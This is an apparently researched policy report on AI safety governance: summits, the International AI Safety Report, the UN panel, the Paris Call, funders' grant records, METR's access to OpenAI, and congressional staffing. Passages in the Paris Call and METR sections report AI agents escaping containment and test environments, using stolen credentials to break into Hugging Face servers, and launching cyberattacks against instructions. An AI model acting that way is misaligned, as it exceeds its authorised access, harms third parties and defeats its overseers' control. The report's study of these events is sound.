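People who work on AI safety have responded by meeting alongside the official programme. Alanoca and Okolo name AI Safety Connect as one of several side events that have become more formal as the summits narrowed. It has also started to meet outside the summits. In September 2026 it invited about 300 ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers to a meeting at UN headquarters during the General Assembly, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a republished *Manila Times* article. The meeting was mainly about what happens when an AI system can pursue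 goals that people did not intend. That is close to Bletchley's original subject, but participants at a side meeting can't commit their governments to anything.

### How scientists produce the International AI Safety Report

The most durable product of the Bletchley summit so far is a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Governments there agreed to support it, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the British government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*. Two shorter updates followed, the second in November 2025 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025)), and the second full edition came out in February 2026.

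A team of more than 30 writers drafts the report from published research. Specialists review the early drafts, which the writers then combine and send to a group of senior scientists, to companies and civil society organizations, and to an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of that panel. China nominated a member, but the United States did not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that reviewed the draft, and the report assesses their products.

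Reviewers can comment, but the writers decide what to change, so governments can't delay the AI report by rejecting a sentence, as they can with an IPCC summary. This helps explain how the writers produced two full editions and two updates in less than 14 months. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings. An official who had signed off on a sentence about loss of control would find it harder to dismiss later.

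Speed matters because AI changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Their report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to help with the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for good evidence.

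The report narrowed its scope as the summits broadened theirs. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though it also covers jobs and human autonomy. Bengio wrote that the narrower scope would complement the work of the new UN panel. A government that wanted to revive the Bletchley agenda would therefore find more recent material in the report than in any summit declaration since Seoul.

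The report depends heavily on the UK. Of the 14 people named as its secretariat, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British state also owns the copyright. The front matter of the 2026 edition gives no end date for the mandate, but it also gives no budget for a third edition. If a British minister moved those nine people to other work, the project would need a new host institution quickly.

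### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly gave its own scientific panel a firmer legal basis. Its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted in August, established a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must publish a summary report every year. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its report there, so governments have a fixed occasion to discuss it. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue deals with military uses of AI.

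The panel published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva. It covers seven areas, from the economy and human rights to culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This broad agenda did not crowd out severe risks, at least in the first report. The central warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that present safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

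The panel and the dialogue have fixed duties but no budget of their own. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. UN staff will therefore have to do the work alongside other duties unless donors pay for more people. A company or government could use its contributions to gain influence, which is presumably why the resolution requires contributions to be public.

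The mandate is not permanent either. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on technology, during the session starting in September 2027. The resolution doesn't abolish them if governments fail to decide, but the review gives any government that dislikes the panel an early chance to weaken it.

None of these three arrangements has both a permanent mandate and secure funding. The UN panel and dialogue come closest to a permanent mandate, because governments have ordered them to report and meet every year. The Geneva summit has funding, but only for one event. The International AI Safety Report has an experienced staff in a government institute, which may be more useful in the short run than a UN resolution, but a change in British priorities could end that support.

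Both reports also depend unusually heavily on Bengio, who chairs one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. This makes it easier to avoid duplication, and a famous scientist can get ministers' attention. But his retirement would affect both reports, and critics who distrust his views on catastrophic risk can dismiss both for that reason.

### News about AI and news about its dangers

An AI summit can produce a lot of news without drawing attention to AI risk. The New Delhi summit had 600,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, according to Alanoca and Okolo. Companies and governments announced investments worth roughly $250 billion, according to DFRLab. The best-known image from the week showed the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to join hands on stage. A count of articles about "AI" would show a major peak in attention, even though much of the news was about business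 and personalities.

A narrower search gives a better idea of interest in severe risks. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) searched the Nexis news database for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search found more than 2,000 articles in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a marked rise from around 2017. An article can contain both terms without connecting them, and the search didn't adjust for the growing volume of AI news, so the figures are rough.

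Nerlich ran the search on 8 June 2023, almost five months before Bletchley. It shows that interest was rising before governments set up any of these institutions, but it can't show how the summits affected coverage. The last British headline in the search was about the planned summit, so Bletchley was producing some news about existential risk before it took place. But public searches for "AI extinction" stayed low.

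A proper test would apply the method of the German study of climate conferences to articles that connect AI with severe harm. The summits' irregular dates would help, because seasonal patterns in the news would be unlikely to explain a rise in coverage around them. It would be harder to separate the summits' effect from that of other AI news. President Biden signed a large executive order on AI two days before Bletchley opened, and the Paris summit began three weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that soon shook stock markets. Four summits is also a very small sample, and the last two were hardly about severe risk.

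### The Paris Call and the events of late 2026

In autumn 2026 governments took up severe AI risk again, but outside the summit series. On 23 September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped containment and, against instructions, launched coordinated cyberattacks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). On 9 November, President Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

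*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies as initial signatories. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

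The signatories named loss of control as a risk, which no summit declaration had done since Seoul. They agreed to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a shared repository and improve the reporting of serious incidents. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The agreement sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks teeth.

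The Paris Call is some evidence that institutions preserve work for later use. Its signatories cited the companies' commitments from Seoul and planned to use the existing international network of AI institutes to make test results comparable, so diplomats didn't have to invent everything in November 2026. But citing earlier commitments is easy, and Macron would probably have called the meeting without these earlier agreements, since recent incidents had given leaders reason enough to worry. The earlier work may have affected the Call's content more than the decision to write it.

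The Paris Call creates continuing tasks, such as maintaining a shared repository and answering alerts, but hardly a recurring duty. It sets no deadline, names no secretariat and gives no date for another meeting. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That could give the signatories an occasion to return to the subject, but the G20 includes the United States and China, which did not join the call.

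Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general can't impose a deadline on governments, so the request by itself doesn't oblige them to act. But it fits the existing calendar. The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance. Those priorities then go to the review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments could take up Guterres's framework and, at the same session, decide whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.

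## Grant records of AI risk funders and research nonprofits

Before 2023, no government had an institute for severe AI risk, but a few private donors had been paying people to study it since 2015. Their grant records help show whether funding continued while public attention was low, and what it had produced by the time attention rose.

### Yearly totals from 2015 to 2021

The first large gift came in January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then a new nonprofit. The institute held an open competition and in July awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff call 2015 a turning point for the field, but Musk's gift did not become a yearly programme.

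The steadier money came from three funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The Long-Term Future Fund began making small grants in 2017. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019, and most of its money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

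Nobody kept an agreed yearly total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects three estimates: one by the Centre for Effective Altruism for 2017, one by the careers charity 80,000 Hours for 2019, and one by the philosopher Toby Ord for 2020. These are listed below with some of the larger gifts and grants.

| Year | Estimated total | Some large gifts and grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | none | Musk's $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
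| 2016 | none | Open Philanthropy's $5.6 million to start a research centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | $9 million | Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI, over three years |
| 2018 | none | Open Philanthropy's first fellowships for doctoral students |
| 2019 | $40 million | Open Philanthropy's $55 million to start a think tank at Georgetown University, over five years |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Open Philanthropy's $2.3 million for doctoral fellowships |
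| 2021 | none | Open Philanthropy's $11 million to the Berkeley centre, over five years; an anonymous donor's $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI risk groups |

The two columns don't match because some grants cover several years. The 2017 estimate is less than a third of the OpenAI grant, and the 2019 estimate is smaller than the Georgetown grant. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) describes its figures as extremely rough. Ord's range is too wide to show whether funding rose or fell after 2019.

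Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. About $73 million of this came in 2022 and $46 million in 2023, which leaves roughly $210 million for the seven years to 2021, or $30 million a year. A similar subtraction gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $10 million for AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and the Long-Term Future Fund less than $3 million before 2022. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied over 90% of what the three funds gave before 2022.

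Funding continued through the years of low public attention and generally grew, but it depended mostly on one couple's fortune and on the judgement of the staff who spent it.

### How the definition changes the total

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts funding for work on the risks of very advanced AI, such as human extinction, and leaves out bias, privacy and job losses. Even within that definition, the total depends on how funders categorize their grants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy listed $2.65 million for MIRI under AI risk, but put a $4.8 million grant under a more general heading. A search of the AI category alone would miss that larger grant, which went to 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work in AI safety among other fields.

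Funding totals also depend heavily on whether they include a single gift. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, probably more than all other donors combined had given for AI risk since 2015. Most counts leave it out because the institute also works on other dangers and did not spend the money that year.

The year 2022 shows how much these choices matter. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety, the FTX Future Fund $32 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million. That makes $117 million, of which Open Philanthropy's share was 73/117, or 62%. Other reasonable definitions give very different shares:

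| What the total includes | Total, $ million | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| All four funds | 117 | 62% |
| All four, but FTX grants only up to June | 105 | 70% |
| The three funds that outlived 2022 | 85 | 86% |
| All four, plus companies, universities and individual donors | 152 | 48% |

The last row adds $35 million, almost all of it the estimated cost of safety teams at four AI companies. That estimate could be too low by $20 million or more. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so tracing grants back to the original donor would raise each of Open Philanthropy's shares slightly. In a count for 2024, posted as a comment on *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of $111.2 million, or 57%.

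### What four grants had produced by 2023

Open Philanthropy credited its early commitment to AI safety with some of the events of 2023. One grantee, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, and others contributed to the Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. A funder has an incentive to believe this about its own grants, but readers can trace particular grants and see which recipients took part.

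The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a pause in advanced AI development, and in July he testified to a Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. The subcommittee would probably have invited him without the grants, because he had already co-written a standard AI textbook and had warned publicly about advanced AI in 2014. The grants paid mainly for his students and colleagues.

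The Centre for the Governance of AI is a clearer case. It began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy also supported, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. In July 2023 its researchers led a paper, with co-authors at several AI companies and universities, that proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and possibly licences for the most advanced models. Three months later, Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Several groups were suggesting such reports, so the paper may not have been the source. Jade Leung, who had helped to found the centre, joined the British government's new AI taskforce in 2023.

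Funding the training of researchers had mixed results, because the fellows came to different views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $7.5 million for the four classes of doctoral students from 2019 to 2022. One fellow, Dan Hendrycks, became director of the Center for AI Safety and organized the extinction statement. Another, Aidan Gomez, co-founded the AI company Cohere and in November 2023 called talk of AI doomsday a distraction from present harms.

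Governments and companies used the technical group most directly. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, where he had led safety work, and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $2.2 million and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.25 million. Its evaluation team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, looking for signs that it could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The team then proposed that companies decide in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop or add safeguards. This proposal became the basis of the frameworks that 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit. The team separated from the centre later in 2023 and took the name METR.

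These cases support the idea that donors can prepare people and proposals during a quiet period, although only the Berkeley centre, the governance centre and the fellowship were long established. The Alignment Research Center was about two years old when GPT-4 came out. The Center for AI Safety was younger still. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.2 million only six months before the extinction statement, so quick, well-timed funding mattered there at least as much as long-term support.

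### What companies and universities would have done anyway

Interest in AI safety was growing outside the donors' network in the same years. In 2016 researchers mostly at Google and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Campos and Schiff credit with helping to bring the subject into mainstream academic research. OpenAI developed much of the method for training models on human feedback, and Anthropic did influential work on how models function internally.

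*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the cost of safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies each team's estimated size by the typical cost of an employee, so the total may leave out much of the spending on computing power. Estimates for universities vary too widely to be of much use, from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much ordinary research on reliable software one counts. The US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe AI in 2023, but Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of it, which makes it hard to separate public from private interest.

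*A genealogy of AI safety* compares the timing of funding and research more systematically, using 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. It finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. Grants can't have started the research in cases where the research came first.

The alarm about AI in 2023 also had causes that had little to do with these donors. ChatGPT made the technology visible to the public, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, left Google to warn about its dangers. Public attention would very likely have risen without the grants. Companies would probably have tested their own models too, since models that misbehave can hurt their business.

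Outside evaluators and independent policy researchers probably had few other potential funders. AI companies had little reason to fund people who might recommend slowing them down, and universities rarely create a new field in a few years. The grants therefore probably did more to increase the expertise available to officials in 2023 than the number of people worried about AI risk.

### The end of the FTX Future Fund and the Future of Humanity Institute

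The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and within months became the second-largest funder of AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut down. Grantees faced demands to return money they had received in the three months before the filing, some of which they had already spent.

The fund had supplied over a quarter of the four funds' money in 2022. Open Philanthropy was badly placed to fill the gap because its assets had fallen by half before recovering, according to a summary of its 2023 report in Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. Its recorded AI safety grants dropped from $73 million in 2022 to $46 million in 2023. The dates of multi-year grants exaggerate the fall, but the largest funder still recorded less grant money in the year public attention peaked. Tallinn increased his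 giving, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for all purposes at $33 million in 2023.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, did much to define AI risk as an academic subject. It closed in April 2024, even though it had donors and its subject was more prominent than ever. The institute belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute attributed its closure to administrative conflict with the faculty.

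In Peters and Hogwood's terms, the university terminated the institute, but parts of the work had already moved. The Centre for the Governance of AI had left the university three years earlier, with its own board and donors, and other former staff worked at companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Leaving saved the policy work, but the Centre gave up the tenure and long time horizons that a university can offer.

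Donors can also choose to leave, as the MacArthur Foundation did with nuclear weapons. After the extinction statement, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety a further $1.87 million, enough for about a year, and called it an "exit grant". The center has survived, but it had to replace a major donor shortly after making headlines around the world.

### The charge that one donor network set the agenda

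Critics say that one circle of donors and friends shaped the field by paying for it. Many in that circle belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Campos and Schiff cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", with shared intellectual habits and a strong preference for technical problems over social ones. Campos and Schiff themselves write that it is difficult to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the foundation express its strategic preferences throughout the field.

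The records partly support this. In the analysis reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The foundation had invited proposals for tests of what language models can do, and much of the money went to those instead. The 2024 projection may have been too low. Still, a change in one funder's priorities can move a young researcher's best chance of a salary from one subject to another within two years.

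The most disputed grant is the $30 million to OpenAI. Some people in the field argue that it increased the danger by helping the company speed up AI. According to Campos and Schiff, Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly earlier or from somebody else, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Open Philanthropy's chief executive did join OpenAI's board. It is plausible that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, since $30 million is small compared with the billions that Microsoft later invested. But that would also limit how much influence the grant could have bought.

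Some of Open Philanthropy's grants also don't fit the charge. It supported MIRI, whose staff were much more pessimistic about making AI safe than Open Philanthropy's own staff. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines the subject broadly enough to include simple AI systems in nuclear command, without assuming superhuman machines. According to a comment on *Historical EA funding data*, most of the money for causes associated with effective altruism may come from grantmakers missing from the usual lists. If so, the lists make the funding look more concentrated than it is.

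The number of funders has certainly grown. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database that covers more than 700 funders, over 4,500 grants and $2.8 billion going back to 2003. Manifund, which maintains the database, cautions that software assigned most of the subject labels and that some totals are guesses. A count of funders also does not show how evenly they share the cost. Moskovitz is now also the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round.

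Donors' preferences can cover more than research topics. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, which it called contrary to its values. It also says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Donors are entitled to set such rules, but in a field with few large donors, grantees may well become more careful about what they say.

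### Funders in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is much larger than it was when the issue drew little public attention. Coefficient Giving's public records list $409 million in 2025 from the two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks. That was about 72% of the giving that Manifund could list for that year. Coefficient Giving plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026.

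| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |

These figures are Manifund's best estimates, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. The public databases also lag. As of November 2026, Coefficient Giving's database did not yet include a $160 million grant to Resolution, a research organization, or more than $70 million for Redwood Research.

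Coefficient Giving has become a substantial standing institution, with 217 employees, 43 of them on teams that make AI grants. Research nonprofits can now move up from small donors to large ones. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a technical group that started with $143,000 in August 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a later grant of $1.6 million to the group, which has since merged with Resolution. Manifund was raising money when it published this example, so it had reason to pick a success.

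Smaller funds remain fragile. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organization, EA Funds. Its managers cited friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. EA Funds started a Transformative AI Fund in its place with about $1 million, a different team and a slightly different scope. Three months after its launch, the new fund had published no grants.

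More of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and is working on at least $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised five years of computing power, which it values at $250 million, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers who accept such support may hesitate to recommend measures that would hurt the donor's business.

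Some funders have rules that limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it passes the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. The separation is incomplete, since Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic.

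### METR and the dismissals at OpenAI

To examine an unreleased model, a nonprofit needs the company's permission as well as money. It often also needs the company's internal records and employees who will explain them. METR depends on this access more than most nonprofits do.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

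On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

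Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also wrote that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

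The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared, and a company can have good reasons to protect security details even from an invited evaluator. The dismissals also don't show that METR has lost access. But employees who believe they could lose their jobs for talking to METR will probably tell it less, and METR may not know what they left out.

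The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies to look for security risks before a model is released. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of the prize money. The prize may make inspections more attractive, but companies can still refuse them.

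## Studies of legislative staff, technology fellowships and policy entrepreneurs

Early grants for work on AI risk mostly funded people outside government. A legislature can use their work only if someone inside it knows the subject and has time to turn an idea into a bill. Aides usually do this, and they are few, busy and likely to leave within a few years.

### Kingdon's policy entrepreneur

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why some proposals become law after years of neglect. He described three streams that develop largely independently: problems that catch officials' attention, policies that specialists work out, and politics, such as elections and changes in the national mood. Occasionally the streams come together and open a short "policy window". Policy entrepreneurs, who may be legislators, aides, lobbyists or academics, keep a proposal ready until then and use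 their time and reputation to advance it.

Preparation matters because specialists may need years to develop a proposal, while a crisis may hold officials' attention for only weeks. For Cairney (2017), the entrepreneur's main tasks therefore include framing the problem, having a solution ready, and acting when policymakers have a motive to choose it. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as writing that entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He also compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that the opportunity matters more than the entrepreneur.

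If an AI system causes a serious accident and a senator wants a bill within days, an aide who has followed the subject for three years already knows which definitions failed last time, which committee has jurisdiction and which member of the other party almost signed. A new aide has to ask whoever is available, often lobbyists, because they usually respond quickly.

Like the histories of arms-control experts, case studies of policy entrepreneurs favour the successes, so they probably exaggerate how often waiting works.

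### How many aides there are and how long they stay

Congress has cut the staff who could keep working on risk issues between peaks of public attention. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), a report for the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, found that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27%. The House Science Committee's staff fell by nearly 45% from 1994 to 2016. Only 2% of congressional staff have a doctorate. GAO's technology team has grown since 2019, but its analysts write studies for Congress and do not draft members' bills.

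*Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (Graves 2018) cites a survey of senior aides by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. In the survey, 81% called access to high-quality expertise "very important", but only 24% were very satisfied with their access. The gap was slightly wider for time and resources to understand policy questions, which 67% called very important and only 6% were very satisfied with. Aides who have no time to read reports from outside experts would gain little from receiving more of them.

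Legislative staff spend a small share of their time on AI. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign* that apparently no House member had an aide in their own office who worked only on AI. Committee staff provide most of the technical knowledge and brief members' aides. The majority party hires most committee staff, so Democrats will choose many of these experts after winning the House in November 2026.

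Low pay makes it harder to keep specialists. The Brennan Center report lists inadequate pay as one cause of high turnover. In 2022 the House set a minimum staff salary of $45,000. That figure is for junior staff, and senior aides earn far more. Even so, an engineer who could work for an AI company would usually have to take a large pay cut to become a legislative aide. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government, pays its fellows between $78,000 and more than $190,000, according to a notice from Rutgers University.

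Aides in members' offices often stay in one post for only two or three years. If the average stay is three years and an aide is equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that a given aide is still there after an issue has received little attention for five years is e^(−5/3), or about 19%.

| Average stay | A given aide remains after five years | At least one of three remains | At least one of ten remains |
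|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 23% | 58% |
| 3 years | 19% | 47% | 88% |
| 4 years | 29% | 64% | 97% |

An issue that depends on one aide will probably lose that aide before public attention returns, whereas a group of ten aides has a good chance of keeping at least one. The last two columns are too optimistic because they assume that aides leave independently, but a whole office closes when its member loses an election. However, an aide who leaves one office may join another, or go to an agency or a think tank, and can still advise former colleagues.

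Congress will have unusually high turnover in January 2027. Political Wire's *Congress Will Lose More Than 800 Years of Experience* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s count of departing members' combined service. Thousands of staff jobs will also open, and Newhouse (2026), in *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*, reports that lawmakers and experts on Congress want former federal employees to apply. Hiring them could bring Congress some of the knowledge that agencies have lost.

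### A randomized trial in 96 offices

The best evidence that outside experts can change what an office writes comes from an experiment by Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), who tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration during the 2019–20 Congress and reported the results in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. In an earlier pilot with ten offices, aides made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. The pilot showed that aides wanted the help but not that it changed legislation, as the programme's developers acknowledge in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology).

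The trial randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups and 226 outside researchers into another two. In the offices that received the programme, a trained policy associate asked aides about their goals and the evidence they needed. The associate then matched each office with a small team of researchers and arranged meetings. Aides could ask the team for briefings, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The other offices received only publicly available research material. All the work was on child and family policy.

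Over the next six months, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, 405 of them on children or families. Of these, 108 contained research language, such as a reference to a study, a statistical result or a call for new research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more of the offices in the programme introduced at least one such bill. There had been no difference in the six months before the trial.

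The size of the effect depends on whether "23.3% more" means a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. About 65% of all offices introduced a child or family bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size, the shares were roughly 72% and 58% on the first reading and about 77% and 54% on the second. Either difference would be a large effect for a few meetings.

The survey results were weaker. Aides in the programme valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues, but they did not value it more for shaping a policy directly or for defending one. The survey measured three outcomes, and the only positive one had a p-value of 0.04, so it could easily be due to chance.

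Research language is also an imperfect sign of a better bill. A sentence ordering an agency to conduct a study counts as research language even if the rest of the bill makes no sense, and researchers who comment on drafts may add such sentences themselves. The Brennan Center report cites a study in which bills with research language were 82% more likely to become law, but members who are serious about passing a bill may also document it more carefully. The trial did not follow its bills to enactment, and the team that developed the programme also evaluated it.

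Offices in the programme were no more likely than the others to introduce a child or family bill of any kind. Crowley and colleagues did not emphasize this result, but it is the most relevant one for the survival of an issue. The programme changed how offices wrote about an issue they were already working on, which was its purpose, but it did not get more of them to take up the issue. Six months is also too short to cover a trough in attention. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial with state legislators, but it too was about the use of research, in this case in public statements.

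A test of whether specialist staff help an issue survive would have to place specialists in randomly chosen offices as attention to the issue was fading, then count those offices' bills, amendments and hearing questions on it for five or ten years. Fellowship programmes could run such a test fairly cheaply whenever more offices want a fellow than there are fellows available.

### Technology fellowships

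A fellowship gives an office a specialist for a year or two at little or no cost. Under a 1970 law, nonprofits can pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the oldest fellowship programme of this kind since 1973. The programme generally requires a doctorate, and scientific societies choose and pay for many of the fellows. TechCongress recruits people with technical backgrounds. Its 2026 class, its sixteenth, has 15 fellows in members' offices and committees of both chambers, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. They advise on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, privacy, export controls and energy.

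The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI and biotechnology and also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. It selects and trains the fellows, then helps them find a host. In a recruitment notice, it reports more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest group so far. Its next round was also open to students and recent graduates, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

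What fellows do afterwards matters because a two-year placement can cover a five-year trough in public attention only if somebody then hires the fellow. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an appraisal written for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's own notice now says "a large majority". Both figures are hard to interpret, since people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a policy career already. A former fellow at a think tank also counts as a success, even if the office that trained them no longer has anyone who understands AI.

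### The dispute over Horizon's donors

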